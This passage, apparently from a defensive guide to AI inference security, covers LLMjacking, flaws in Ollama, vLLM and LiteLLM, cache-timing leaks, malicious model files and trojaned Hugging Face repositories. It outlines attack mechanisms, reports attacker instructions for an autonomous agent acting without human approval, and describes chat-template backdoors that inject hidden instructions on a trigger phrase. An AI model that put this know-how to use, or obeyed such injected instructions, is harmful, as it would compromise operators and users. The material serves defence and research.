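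Other groups sell access to the servers. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026) summarises a Pillar Security investigation into one operation that scanned for open servers, tested the quality of their answers, and sold access at a discount through its own gateway.

Resellers also use stolen keys to paid models. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes "transfer stations", services that pass customers' prompts to official providers using a rotating pool of credentials. Many customers are developers looking for lower prices. The operators get keys from sources including carelessly shared files, infected computers and malicious software packages. Google's researchers found access on sale at up to 97% off, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report.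 Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account.

Attackers have also started using strangers' models to run attacks. In March 2026, Zenity Labs caught three operators connecting their own agents to its decoys. One had instructed an agent to attack a French auction site and kept telling it to retry, but Zenity blocked the attempt.

*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a more automated version, which Symantec reported in October. The attackers sent one of Symantec's decoys complete instructions for an agent, apparently believing that a real model would carry them out. The agent was to find new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The instructions came with about 74 tools, including some for finding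 more open models and leaked keys. The decoy didn't run any of the tools. It also logged more than 127,000 requests from outside, but most were ordinary probing. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec doesn't say how many victims the agent compromised. The report is good evidence of what the attackers intended, but much weaker evidence that the agent works.

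### What one hijacking can cost

If a stranger uses the insurer's own inference server, the loss is limited because the machine can compute only so much and the company already pays for it. The intruder adds to the electricity bill and slows down the claims handlers, but can't run up a huge bill unless the company's cloud adds machines automatically when demand rises.

A key to a paid provider may have no spending limit. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) reports a case from Google's researchers in which a thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim owing nearly $1 million. That is roughly $2 per call and $125,000 per hour.

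If a thief used the insurer's key at the same rate from ten in the evening until six the next morning, the company would owe about $1 million. If the provider strictly enforced a limit of $2,000 a day, it would cut off the key after about 1,000 calls, or roughly one minute. The limit has to be on the company's account with the provider, because a thief who has the provider's key can bypass the gateway and its budget for the application's virtual key.

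Many providers bill for usage afterward, so a company without limits or alerts may learn of the theft from its invoice. Unit 42 says victims have little chance of getting the money back. Thieves can profit even if they earn only a small fraction of what the victim loses. Jet Night, the service in Google's case, charges about $60 a month, so it would need almost 17,000 subscribers to take in $1 million in a month.

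Small accounts are also at risk. Tech Newsday's *Researchers identify thousands of live Google API keys with Gemini access* mentions a Reddit user who alleged that a stolen key led to $82,314 in charges over two days, on an account that normally cost $180 a month.

### Defences, from most to least effective

Restoring Ollama's default helps most, because the server then accepts connections only from its own machine and outsiders can't reach it. The programmer with the laptop loses nothing by this, though it doesn't stop a malicious program already on the laptop. Docker users have to restrict Docker's setting as well, and Cornelißen adds that before Docker 28.0.0, other machines on the same local network could still connect. The insurer's chatbot can't use this defence if its gateway and inference server are on different machines.

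Servers that other machines need to reach should have a login. For Ollama, this means adding a *reverse proxy*, a program that receives requests first and can reject those without a valid credential. An example proxy setup in Ollama's documentation only forwards requests, so the operator has to add the login. A login doesn't stop someone with a stolen credential, and stolen cloud credentials were the most common way attackers got in among Google's cases. Credentials that expire quickly give a thief less time to use them. A flaw in the proxy can also let attackers past the login.

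Network rules can make a stolen credential useless outside the company. The insurer can allow only its gateway to connect to the inference server, and Unit 42 recommends similarly restricting where a provider's key will work, if that option is available. Rules for outgoing traffic also help. If the server can contact only approved model hubs, it can't fetch a model from a stranger's address. But an attacker who has taken over the gateway can still reach the server, because the rules allow the gateway to connect.

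Quotas limit the loss after someone has got in. In May 2026, an attacker with access to a company's cloud account sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service's rate limit took effect, according to Shivam in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*. Limits on individual accounts may not be enough, because one attacker kept creating and deleting accounts to get around them, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. A thief with administrator rights may be able to remove the limits. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig points out in IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* that someone who uses only a little may never trigger an alert.

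An inventory lets a company find forgotten servers and apply the other defences to them, though it blocks no attacks itself. Cornelißen recommends testing one's own servers from an outside network, including rented machines that someone set up "just for testing". The inventory should also cover AI services that the company has switched off, because Google's researchers saw attackers switch such services on. If a server lists a model that nobody on the team can explain, the safest response is to disconnect the server, save the evidence, replace its credentials and rebuild it. A list with no unexplained models is less informative, because an intruder can delete entries before leaving.

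## Which flaws in inference servers and gateways let attackers in?

A login and a careful network setup keep strangers out only if the programs behind them work correctly. Inference servers and gateways sometimes contain programming flaws that let a caller read the server's memory, run code on it, reach other machines through it or get past its login. Most known flaws have a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a separate list of flaws that attackers have already used and sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix them.

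### Reading past the end of a model file

A model file stores its weights in tables and lists each table's dimensions in a header. A program multiplies the dimensions to work out how many numbers to read. In older versions of Ollama, a caller could upload a file whose header described a table of a million numbers when the file held only a fraction of them. When Ollama converted the table to a different precision, it still read a million numbers, continuing past the file's data into whatever came next in the server's memory.

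GCVE's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a copy of the full report by the security company Cyera, traces the error to one step in the conversion. Ollama's developers work in Go, a language that normally stops a program when it tries to read outside its own data. For this step, they used Go's "unsafe" package, which removes that protection.

Ollama then saved the converted numbers, including the stray memory, as a new model, which the caller could send to a machine of their choice using Ollama's ordinary upload feature. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482*, neither creating a model nor uploading one requires a login. The stray memory could contain other people's prompts, an application's standing instructions, and *environment variables*, the settings a program receives when it starts, which often include keys. If the insurer's chatbot ran on Ollama, a stranger might get a claims handler's question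 about sick leave and the company's token for the model hub.

Ollama fixed the flaw by comparing the declared size with the real size before converting anything. OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, lists 0.17.1 as the first safe version. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), the company's shorter advisory, overstates who was at risk by saying that Ollama listens on all network addresses by default. A plain installation doesn't, so outsiders could use the flaw only against servers that someone had opened to the network.

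### Messages that run code

Many inference servers pass data between their processes with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Its function for receiving Python objects unpacks them with *pickle*, Python's own format for storing objects. Pickle data can contain instructions that Python runs during unpacking, which also makes the format dangerous in model files. The risk is small while only the server's own processes can send messages. But if the port that receives them is open to a network and requires no credential, anyone who can connect to it can run code on the machine.

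Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how this mistake spread. The company's researchers found it in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied whole files from one project to another. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular had borrowed code from both projects.

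The projects fixed this flaw in different ways. Meta and Modular replaced pickle with formats that can carry only data. vLLM switched its default to a newer engine that doesn't have the flaw. NVIDIA added a code to each message, computed with a shared secret, so that the receiver can reject messages from senders who don't have the secret. NVIDIA's fix works only if the secret is kept, whereas a data-only format is safe to unpack no matter who sent it.

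Oligo demonstrated working attacks on the NVIDIA and Modular servers but doesn't report a real break-in through this flaw. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet. Some clearly belonged to inference servers in production, though an open port doesn't show that the program behind it uses pickle. The copying is also a problem because fixing vLLM doesn't fix the copy in SGLang, and a scan for vulnerable versions of vLLM won't find that copy. When Oligo published its findings in late 2025, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve had no fix.

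### Fetching addresses for a stranger

When a model accepts pictures, a caller can often send a picture's web address instead of the picture itself, and the server downloads it. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), versions of the inference server LMDeploy before 0.12.3 downloaded from any address without checking it. A caller could give an address that only the server can reach, such as that of a database on the same machine, an attack called *server-side request forgery*. Even if the download fails, the error message may show the caller whether anything is listening at that address.

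On a rented cloud machine, the internal address most useful to an attacker is usually that of the *metadata service*, which gives programs on the machine temporary credentials for the owner's cloud account. On inference machines, those credentials often grant broad permissions, including access to stored models and training data.

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attack on the cloud security company's decoy LMDeploy server. The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes, first trying the metadata service, then looking for two kinds of database and testing whether the server could make outside connections. They also switched between two models, perhaps because some models refuse suspicious inputs. A refusal would not have prevented the fetch, because LMDeploy fetched the address before the model received anything.

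LMDeploy's developers added a check that rejects internal addresses. Sysdig thinks operators get the most for their effort by requiring the newer version of Amazon's metadata service. That version gives out credentials only to a program that has first obtained a session token, and an attacker can't obtain one through a flaw that only downloads pages. Requiring it also helps against similar flaws in other servers, including ones nobody has found yet.

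### Gateways that admit the wrong caller

LiteLLM's gateway, in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, looked up virtual keys by inserting whatever the caller sent directly into the text of a database query. A caller could send a "key" that ended early and continued with a query of their own, a technique called *SQL injection*. Clark (2026) explains in *CVE-2026-42208* that the gateway ran this query while it was still deciding whether to let the caller in, so the attacker needed no credential. The repaired version sends the key separately from the query, and the database treats it only as a value to look up. Dholakia and Jaffer, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, say in *Security Update* that the practical effect depended on the database's permissions and contents.

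Another error involved the Host header, a line in every web request that names the site the caller wants. The caller can put anything in this line. LiteLLM's login check identified the requested page from an address that Starlette, its web framework, had partly rebuilt from the Host header, but the code that served the page used the real path. As MITRE's *CVE-2026-49468* records, a crafted header could make the check treat a request for a protected management page as one for a public page, and the gateway would then serve the protected page.

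The fix in version 1.84.0 makes the login check use the real path as well. LiteLLM's *Fixed in 1.84.0+* says that the bypass affected only deployments where the operator runs the gateway, has an older version and lets untrusted callers reach it. Any outdated gateway on the public internet meets these conditions. A reverse proxy in front of the gateway can help if it checks the header, but some proxies pass the header on unchanged.

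A third flaw made the bypass more serious. LiteLLM lets users test a tool server before saving its settings, and until version 1.83.7 anyone with a valid key, however limited, could use this feature to run commands on the gateway's machine. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai removed the need for a key by exploiting the underlying error in Starlette. Together, the two flaws let an attacker without a key take control of the machine.

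On 2 September 2026, CISA added seven flaws, including one in LiteLLM, to its list of those under attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). Callahan, in *Three-of-Seven CISA KEV Additions Now Target AI Infrastructure*, identifies the LiteLLM flaw as CVE-2026-59822, which made any string work as a key to a gateway's tools. Some callers present a token meant for a tool server behind the gateway. The gateway can't validate these tokens, so when a key failed LiteLLM's own check, the code tried treating it as one of them. It then replaced the failed result with an empty identity record, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-59822*. Wiz, whose researchers discovered the flaw, reports in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* that the empty record carried no restrictions. LiteLLM version 1.84.0 closes this route.

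An outside audit after the March attack found another flaw, which Dholakia and Jaffer describe in another notice titled *Security Update*. A LiteLLM cache stored logged-in users under the first 20 characters of their tokens. Different users' tokens can begin with the same characters, so an attacker could forge a token that matched someone else's entry and take over their session. The flaw affected only gateways with an optional login method switched on. LiteLLM now uses a hash of the whole token.

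### Why a gateway is worth more than one server

An attacker who takes over the insurer's inference server gets its models, the prompts passing through it and some computing time. The gateway's keys also give access to the company's accounts with outside providers, and often to its database and internal tools. Clark says the stored credentials often include a key with a monthly spending limit in the tens of thousands of dollars, or one with administrator rights over a provider account. By default, LiteLLM accepts its virtual keys from any network address, so a thief can use a stolen one from anywhere that can reach the gateway.

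Microsoft (2026) investigated a real compromise of a LiteLLM gateway. Microsoft thinks the attacker probably got in by combining the Starlette error with the tool-testing feature. The attacker's program searched the gateway's environment variables for anything that looked like a key or password and sent out what it found. It then used the database password it found to copy the tables of models and virtual keys. The attacker also installed software to mine cryptocurrency and left a way to get back in.

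Microsoft also describes an attack on RAGFlow, a program that lets models search a company's documents. The attacker altered the program to send them a copy of each new provider key that someone entered. A company that replaced its keys before cleaning the machine would therefore give the attacker the replacements too.

Attackers often try to steal the provider keys that gateways hold. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports almost 3,000 attempts on its decoys to redirect a gateway's outgoing requests to the attacker's server, which would have sent the provider keys along with them. Attempts on decoys don't show how often the method works. Attackers can enter some real gateways with just the default master key. Wiz scanned 3,074 public LiteLLM gateways in February 2026 and found that 294 accepted it, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*.

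Removing the gateway wouldn't necessarily help the insurer. Each application would then need its own copy of the providers' keys, and the insurer would have more places to protect and no single place to set budgets or revoke someone's access.

### What response times can reveal

A shared server can leak information even when its login works and its code does what the developers intended. The server has to process the whole prompt before the model starts its answer. With *prompt caching*, if a new prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, the server can reuse the stored results for that part, and the answer starts sooner. When customers share a cache, one of them can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send that text and time the response. A fast response suggests that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

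Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether commercial providers had this problem. They used prompts of random letters, which no real customer would have sent, so that they knew what could be in the cache. In one set of trials, an account playing the victim sent a prompt, and a second account then sent one with the same beginning. In the other set, the second account sent a new prompt. They recorded how long each response took to start and tested statistically whether both sets of times could have come from the same distribution. If responses to the matching prompts reliably started sooner, the provider was caching. They repeated the test with accounts belonging to the same user, the same organisation or different organisations to find out who shared the cache.

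Researchers tested 17 providers and found caching at 8. At 7 of those, including OpenAI, at least one model shared its cache among all customers. Response times also showed caching in OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for searching. A server can reuse the beginning of a prompt only if the model processes each token without looking at later ones, so the caching was evidence that the embedding model works this way, which OpenAI had not said publicly.

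The test shows that a stranger could confirm a guess about a customer's prompt, which is much less than being able to read it. The attacker has to guess the beginning of the text exactly, and network delays make the timings less reliable. Each guess also enters the cache, so repeating it would get a fast response whether or not anyone else had used it. The risk is greatest for prompts with a predictable form. If the insurer's staff always began with "Summarise the claim of" and a customer's name, an attacker could try a list of names.

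Gu and colleagues ran their tests in autumn 2024 and told the providers before publishing. At least five providers made changes, so the results don't describe those services today. The standard fix is to give each customer a separate cache, though the server then processes some identical text more than once. On its own server, the insurer could share the cache of its standing instructions, which are the same for everyone, and give each handler a separate cache for what they type.

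### Limiting what an intruder can reach

Good isolation can make a flaw useless to attackers, or much less harmful, before a patch exists. Against the Ollama flaw, it helps to let ordinary callers send prompts but not create or upload models. Operators of vLLM and related software can restrict the ports for internal messages to a private network. Sysdig recommends that inference machines connect only to the storage that holds their models and to the logging system. That rule would also have stopped an altered Ollama server from sending its memory to an attacker's machine. For gateways, the important step is to keep the management pages off the internet, which is easy for the insurer because only its own administrators need them.

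*Least privilege* means giving each program and person only the permissions they need. Microsoft recommends running the gateway under its own account, with access only to the parts of the database it uses. The insurer should also test these permissions by logging in as a limited user, because a missing check can leave a user with an administrator's powers even when the settings show limited access. Check Point, which found two of LiteLLM's flaws, gives this advice in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026).

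Microsoft also advises keeping provider keys in a separate secret store instead of in environment variables. This would have blocked the attacker's simplest step in the LiteLLM case, but the gateway still needs the keys to work, so an intruder who can run code inside it may get the keys wherever the company stores them. Wiz saw attackers on its decoys search the running program for the master key.

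An inference server or gateway rarely needs to start a command shell, so Wiz recommends an alert whenever one does. The alert can reveal an intruder who got in through an unknown flaw.

### How quickly operators have to patch

Clark's team at Sysdig also had a decoy LiteLLM gateway, which recorded an attempted SQL injection soon after the warning. Sysdig measures the delay from when a warning appears in GitHub's main database, because automatic alert services draw on that database. Both LMDeploy and LiteLLM had published warnings on their own project pages days earlier, so the delays are longer if counted from then.

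| Flaw | First attempt after the project's own warning | First attempt after GitHub's main listing |
|---|---|---|
| LMDeploy, fetching addresses | 3 days 12 hours | 12 hours 31 minutes |
| LiteLLM, SQL injection | 5 days 7 hours | 36 hours 7 minutes |

These times come from decoys, so other attackers may have started earlier elsewhere. Sysdig set up the LMDeploy decoy only after the main listing, so it would have missed any earlier attacks. The LiteLLM attacker went directly to the tables that hold keys and provider credentials, but Clark saw no sign that the attacker used any stolen key.

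Either way of counting leaves too little time for a company that installs updates once a month. Waiting for CISA's list is also too slow for operators of exposed gateways, though a listing is good evidence that a flaw is dangerous. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, reported the listing of the SQL injection flaw on 11 May, about two weeks after the attempt on the decoy. When CISA listed the tool-testing flaw in June, it gave federal agencies another two weeks to act.

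Patching a gateway doesn't protect keys that have already been stolen. Clark advises anyone whose vulnerable gateway was reachable from the internet to replace every key in it, even without evidence of theft, and to check the providers' bills for unfamiliar use.

### Does publishing a fix help attackers first?

Developers of open-source software usually publish a fix as a change to the code, which attackers can read as easily as users can. In the spring, LiteLLM released fixes before publishing warnings, so that users would have something to install when they learned of a flaw. By October the company had decided that this order no longer worked. LiteLLM (2026) argues that anyone can now give an AI model the old and new code and ask what the developers fixed, so attackers can use the release to find the flaw.

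LiteLLM tried a different approach with a flaw that let an outsider become a gateway administrator. On 6 October it gave the fix privately to its enterprise customers, the only ones affected, and on 27 October it published the fix and an explanation. LiteLLM calls the trial a success because customers had time to upgrade before attackers had the details. But the secrecy lasted a week longer than planned because the company struggled to reach every customer and confirm that they had installed the fix. Its release engineers had to build and test everything twice, and this took up most of their three weeks. LiteLLM still plans to make the process permanent for the most severe flaws.

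Wiz supports the reasoning, saying attackers often use new flaws as soon as the fixes appear in code. Sysdig's two cases fit it less well. LiteLLM had released its SQL injection fix before publishing any warning, yet the first attempt Clark saw came after the main listing. The LMDeploy attacker apparently didn't need to study the fix either, because the warning named the file and the missing check. Developers could make attacks somewhat harder by leaving such details out of the first announcement.

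Keeping quiet about a security flaw puts users at risk, as happened with Ollama. Cyera's researcher reported the flaw on 2 February 2026 and confirmed a proposed fix on 25 February. The next day, the researcher warned Ollama that people wouldn't know to install the fix quickly unless Ollama called it a security patch. The flaw didn't get a public CVE number until 1 May. During those two months, anyone who studied the code could have found the flaw, but a company that relied on CVE alerts would not have been alerted.

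An unpublished fix also has to be kept from attackers. The attacker who broke into LiteLLM in October gained control of all its repositories during the three weeks when the fix was secret. If one of them contained the fix, the attacker could have read it before publication.

A short private period makes sense when a flaw affects a small group of customers whom the developer can contact, as it did in LiteLLM's trial. It would be harder to justify for free software that people download anonymously, because the developer can't warn them privately and they would stay vulnerable while others had the fix. For that software, it is better to publish the fix and a clear warning to upgrade together, and to hold back the technical details for a few days.

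## How can opening a model file run an attacker's code?

Even if the insurer has closed its inference server to strangers and installed every patch, it still has to load a model that somebody else made. In memory, a running model is a structure of layers, settings and tables of weights. To store or send the model, a program turns this structure into a sequence of bytes, a process called *serialisation*. Another program later rebuilds the structure. Some file formats only describe the finished structure, but others contain instructions for building it. A program that loads such a file may carry out whatever instructions the file's author put there.

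### Pickle files contain instructions

Pickle, the Python format behind the messaging flaw in vLLM and SGLang, stores instructions. Python runs them in order and keeps unfinished objects on a *stack*, a pile where it adds and removes items at the top, as Qin, Li and colleagues explain in *DITTO* (2026). Most instructions do routine work, such as adding a number to a list, but others import a function from any Python module on the machine, call a function with arguments from the file, or change objects that already exist outside the model.

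Honest developers need these instructions to rebuild complicated models, but an attacker can use them to import and call a function that starts other programs. The attacker's code runs while Python is loading the file, and the file can still produce a model that works normally. If the insurer's engineer loaded such a file on the inference server, the attacker's code could read anything the server can, including its token for the model hub.

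Python's documentation warns people to unpickle only data they trust. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) applied the warning to machine learning and introduced Fickling, a tool for examining pickle files without running them. Attackers have used the method. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Machine Learning Model Attack Discovered on PyPI* describes three packages that posed as a toolkit for Alibaba's AI services. They had no working AI functions, and their model files contained a program that stole information about the user and the network. The packages were downloaded about 1,600 times before they were removed.

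Pickle is also still common. Qin and colleagues checked 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, all with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

### Safetensors files contain numbers

Hugging Face created the safetensors format so that people could share weights without sharing code. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the first eight bytes of a file give the length of the header that follows. The header lists the name, number type, dimensions and position of each table of weights, and may also contain plain-text notes. The rest of the file is raw numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function.

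| Step | Loading a pickle file | Loading a safetensors file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the next instruction | Read the header |
| 2 | If it names a function, import it | Check that the listed tables fit the data |
| 3 | If it calls a function, run it | Copy the numbers into memory |
| 4 | Repeat until the "stop" instruction | Stop at the end of the data |
| Result | A model, plus the effects of any other code that ran | Named tables of numbers |

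A simple format can still have a faulty loader, as Ollama's trouble with false table dimensions showed. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI therefore ordered an outside audit of safetensors. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) reported three medium-severity flaws and none of high severity. It found that the library didn't check the header carefully enough against the size of the data. The current specification requires the header to account for every byte of the data, and the library rejects headers over 100 megabytes. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the audit allowed the three organisations to adopt the format as their default.

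But a server can't run a model from a table of numbers alone. It also needs the number and type of layers, and the format for laying out a conversation. That information usually comes from other parts of the model artefact, which an attacker can alter instead.

### Configuration that names code to run

Unit 42 found this problem in three libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo; Salesforce's Uni2TS, which forecasts trends from data over time; and FlexTok, an image-processing library from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. All three read a model's settings and passed them to Hydra, a configuration tool that Meta maintains. One setting names the kind of object to create. The libraries' developers apparently overlooked that Hydra accepts the name of any function there and calls it with arguments from the same settings. An attacker could therefore run code by editing a few lines of text in the settings.

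Uni2TS and FlexTok load weights only from safetensors files, but this didn't protect them. FlexTok could take its settings from the text notes in a safetensors header. The safetensors loader correctly returned the notes as text, and FlexTok then passed them to Hydra.

The developers fixed the flaws with *allow-lists*, which permit only approved names. NeMo's fix also checks what each name leads to, because a name that starts inside NeMo can lead to an operating-system function that NeMo has imported. Hydra's developers instead wrote a list of forbidden names, which is weaker because one function can have several names. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had seen no attacks using these flaws, although the one in NeMo had probably existed since 2020. Other libraries may contain the same mistake. Unit 42 found that models on Hugging Face use more than 100 Python libraries, almost 50 of which use Hydra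 in some way.

In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) found six similar flaws in Keras and Skops, two tools whose formats describe a model's structure in ordinary text. Keras ignored its "safe mode" setting, without warning, when someone loaded an older type of file. Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer considered safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary, but Keras's developers still fixed the flaw.

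The name "safe mode" seems to reassure people. Digregorio and colleagues showed Keras code to 53 people who had loaded or shared models and asked how comfortable they would be running it. The average comfort rating rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, a large effect, though the sample was small.

### Chat templates

A *chat template* arranges a conversation in the layout that the model learned in training and marks which parts come from the company, the user and the model. Most templates are small programs, and the inference server runs one for every prompt. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier flaw in which a package ran templates without restrictions, so a template could run code on the machine. Developers can prevent this with a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that keeps a program away from the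 rest of the machine.

A sandbox doesn't stop a template from changing the prompt, because templates exist to write the prompt. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to the templates of 18 models without changing the weights. When a chosen phrase appeared in the user's message, the altered template inserted hidden instructions ahead of the operator's own. Factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average. In another test, the models gave out web addresses the attacker had chosen more than 80% of the time. The researchers measured no decline in the models' answers when the phrase was absent.

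Hugging Face's scanners flagged none of the altered files. A filter that checks the claims handler's message wouldn't catch the hidden instructions either, because they come from the template. The risk is greatest with GGUF, a format that packs the template and weights into one file, because volunteers make many of these files from other developers' models. But people can read templates, and the more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 had only 3,130 distinct ones. An engineer can compare the template in a download with the one the original developer published.

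### The fake Privacy Filter

An attacker can persuade people to run a malicious script without exploiting a flaw in any file format. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model for removing personal information from text, according to The Hacker News (2026). Someone then copied its description into another Hugging Face repository, "Open-OSS/privacy-filter", and added an instruction to start the model with a script from that repository.

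HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the script first ran decoy code that looked like a model loading. Then a function whose name suggested an integrity check fetched a command from a public website and ran it. The attacker could change the command at any time without touching the repository. On Windows, the result was a program that stole browser passwords, login sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without showing an error.

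HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found the repository on 7 May, and Hugging Face removed it. The repository had reached the top of the hub's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 recorded downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer believes the attacker almost certainly inflated these numbers. It has strong evidence for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. It has no such evidence for the downloads, though anyone who faked the likes had the same reason to fake the downloads. Even genuine downloads wouldn't show how many people ran the script on Windows, and HiddenLayer doesn't estimate the number of victims.

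HiddenLayer also found almost the same script in six repositories from another account, most of them named after well-known models. It advises anyone who ran one of these scripts on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every credential stored on it.

### Three ways to check a file

A *static scanner* checks a file for signs of danger without running it. A loader with an allow-list refuses any file that uses a function not on the list. An engineer can also load the file in an isolated environment and watch what it does.

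Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, compared these methods on 334 files, 59 of which they counted as malicious. Their own tool, MOAT, runs each model, records its requests to the operating system and compares them with a short list of what harmless models do. For example, a model has to read its own file, but it has no obvious reason to contact another computer while loading.

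| Method | Tool | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static scan | ModelScan | 8.5% | 12.7% |
| General allow-list | PyTorch's weights-only mode | 0% | 42.5% |
| Allow-list made for each library | PickleBall | 0% | 26.5% |
| Isolated run, looking for a few known signs | ModelTracer | 28.8% | 0.4% |
| Isolated run, looking for anything unexpected | MOAT | 0% | 0% |

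MOAT's perfect score depends partly on what counts as malicious. Earlier researchers had labelled 21 more of these files malicious. Most of them only print a message or do something equally minor, so the MOAT researchers counted them as harmless. Under the earlier labels, MOAT misses 26.2% of the malicious files, while ModelScan's false alarms fall to 6.3%. The relabelling makes sense if the question is whether a file harms the machine, but a model file that only prints a message has still run a stranger's code.

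The allow-lists' figures are high partly because PyTorch's weights-only mode is designed to load only weights and therefore refuses many complete models.

MOAT caught all 31 demonstrations in a separate test of unfamiliar attacks, including four based on a flaw that wasn't yet public. But a malicious file could evade it by waiting until the test ends, or by doing nothing harmful when it detects monitoring. Digregorio and colleagues knew of no model files that try to detect monitoring, but MOAT would have no defence against one. The program that the fake Privacy Filter installed did check for virtual machines and debugging tools, so some attackers who target model users already know this technique. MOAT also tests only model files, so it wouldn't examine a separate script that users start by hand.

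Static scanners fail for other reasons. A scanner may unpack a file differently from the program that loads it and so miss the dangerous part, or it may not support the file's format. In their 2025 study, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded demonstrations of the six flaws they had found to Hugging Face, with the company's permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. The hub labelled two of the demonstrations "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. It also gave the label "Unsafe" to harmless Keras models that had a common kind of custom layer.

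False alarms are common because harmless and malicious files often use the same functions. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 pickle files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in their sample of popular repositories, and every one was harmless. On a larger test set, PickleScan, which the hub uses, caught every malicious file it managed to scan but also flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. Fickling flagged 99.5% of the harmless files with its default settings, compared with 42.5% in the MOAT study, so the false alarm rate depends heavily on the test files and settings.

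Qin and colleagues' own scanner traces a pickle file's instructions without running the risky ones, then asks a language model what the instructions are for. It caught all 92 malicious files and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. With a smaller language model, GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the malicious files. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model, though the one attempt that Qin and colleagues describe failed.

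### How many flagged files are malicious?

Malicious files are rare, so even a modest false-alarm rate buries them. Digregorio and colleagues also used MOAT to load 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and they confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. At that rate, a million files would include about 295 malicious ones. Suppose the million go through a scanner with ModelScan's error rates from the table, so that it catches 91.5% of malicious files and flags 12.7% of harmless ones:

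- Malicious files flagged: 295 × 0.915 ≈ 270
- Harmless files flagged: 999,705 × 0.127 ≈ 126,963
- Malicious share of all flagged files: 270 ÷ (270 + 126,963) ≈ 0.2%

Only about one flagged file in 470 would be malicious. At ten minutes per file, one engineer would need more than ten years to check all the flagged files, and the scanner would still have missed 25 malicious ones. Catching those 25 would barely change the share of flagged files that are malicious. That share would rise to about one in 25 if the scanner missed nothing and its false alarm rate fell to 0.7%, the rate Qin and colleagues' scanner achieved.

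The inputs to this estimate are rough. Nobody manually checked the files that MOAT passed, and the researchers excluded another 10,815 files because software needed to process them was missing, so malicious files may be more common than estimated. ModelScan's false-alarm rate comes from a test collection and may differ considerably across the whole hub. Still, scans of the hub support the same conclusion. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories there and reported problems in 51,700 models, or roughly one for every 27 repositories. Many of those reports probably concerned risky features rather than attacks.

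### Loading a stranger's model

The most useful step for the insurer is to load models in a way that doesn't rely on a scanner to catch malicious code. Its engineer can choose safetensors weights and have vLLM build the model from vLLM's own code, with the setting that permits code from the model's repository switched off. A file from an unknown source then has far fewer ways to run code.

If a model exists only as a pickle file, the engineer should load it with PyTorch's weights-only mode. However, *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) reports a memory error that bypasses this mode. The first load should therefore happen on a disposable machine with no credentials and no network connection, where there would be little for malicious code to steal and no way to send it out. The engineer can convert the weights to safetensors there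 and copy only the new file to the inference server.

Loading the model in isolation doesn't protect against an altered chat template, because the template does its harm later, when it formats the prompts. The engineer has to read the template or compare it with the original. The engineer also can't tell from a clean template or a safe file format how the weights will make the model behave.

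## Can a backdoor be hidden in a model's weights, and can it be found?

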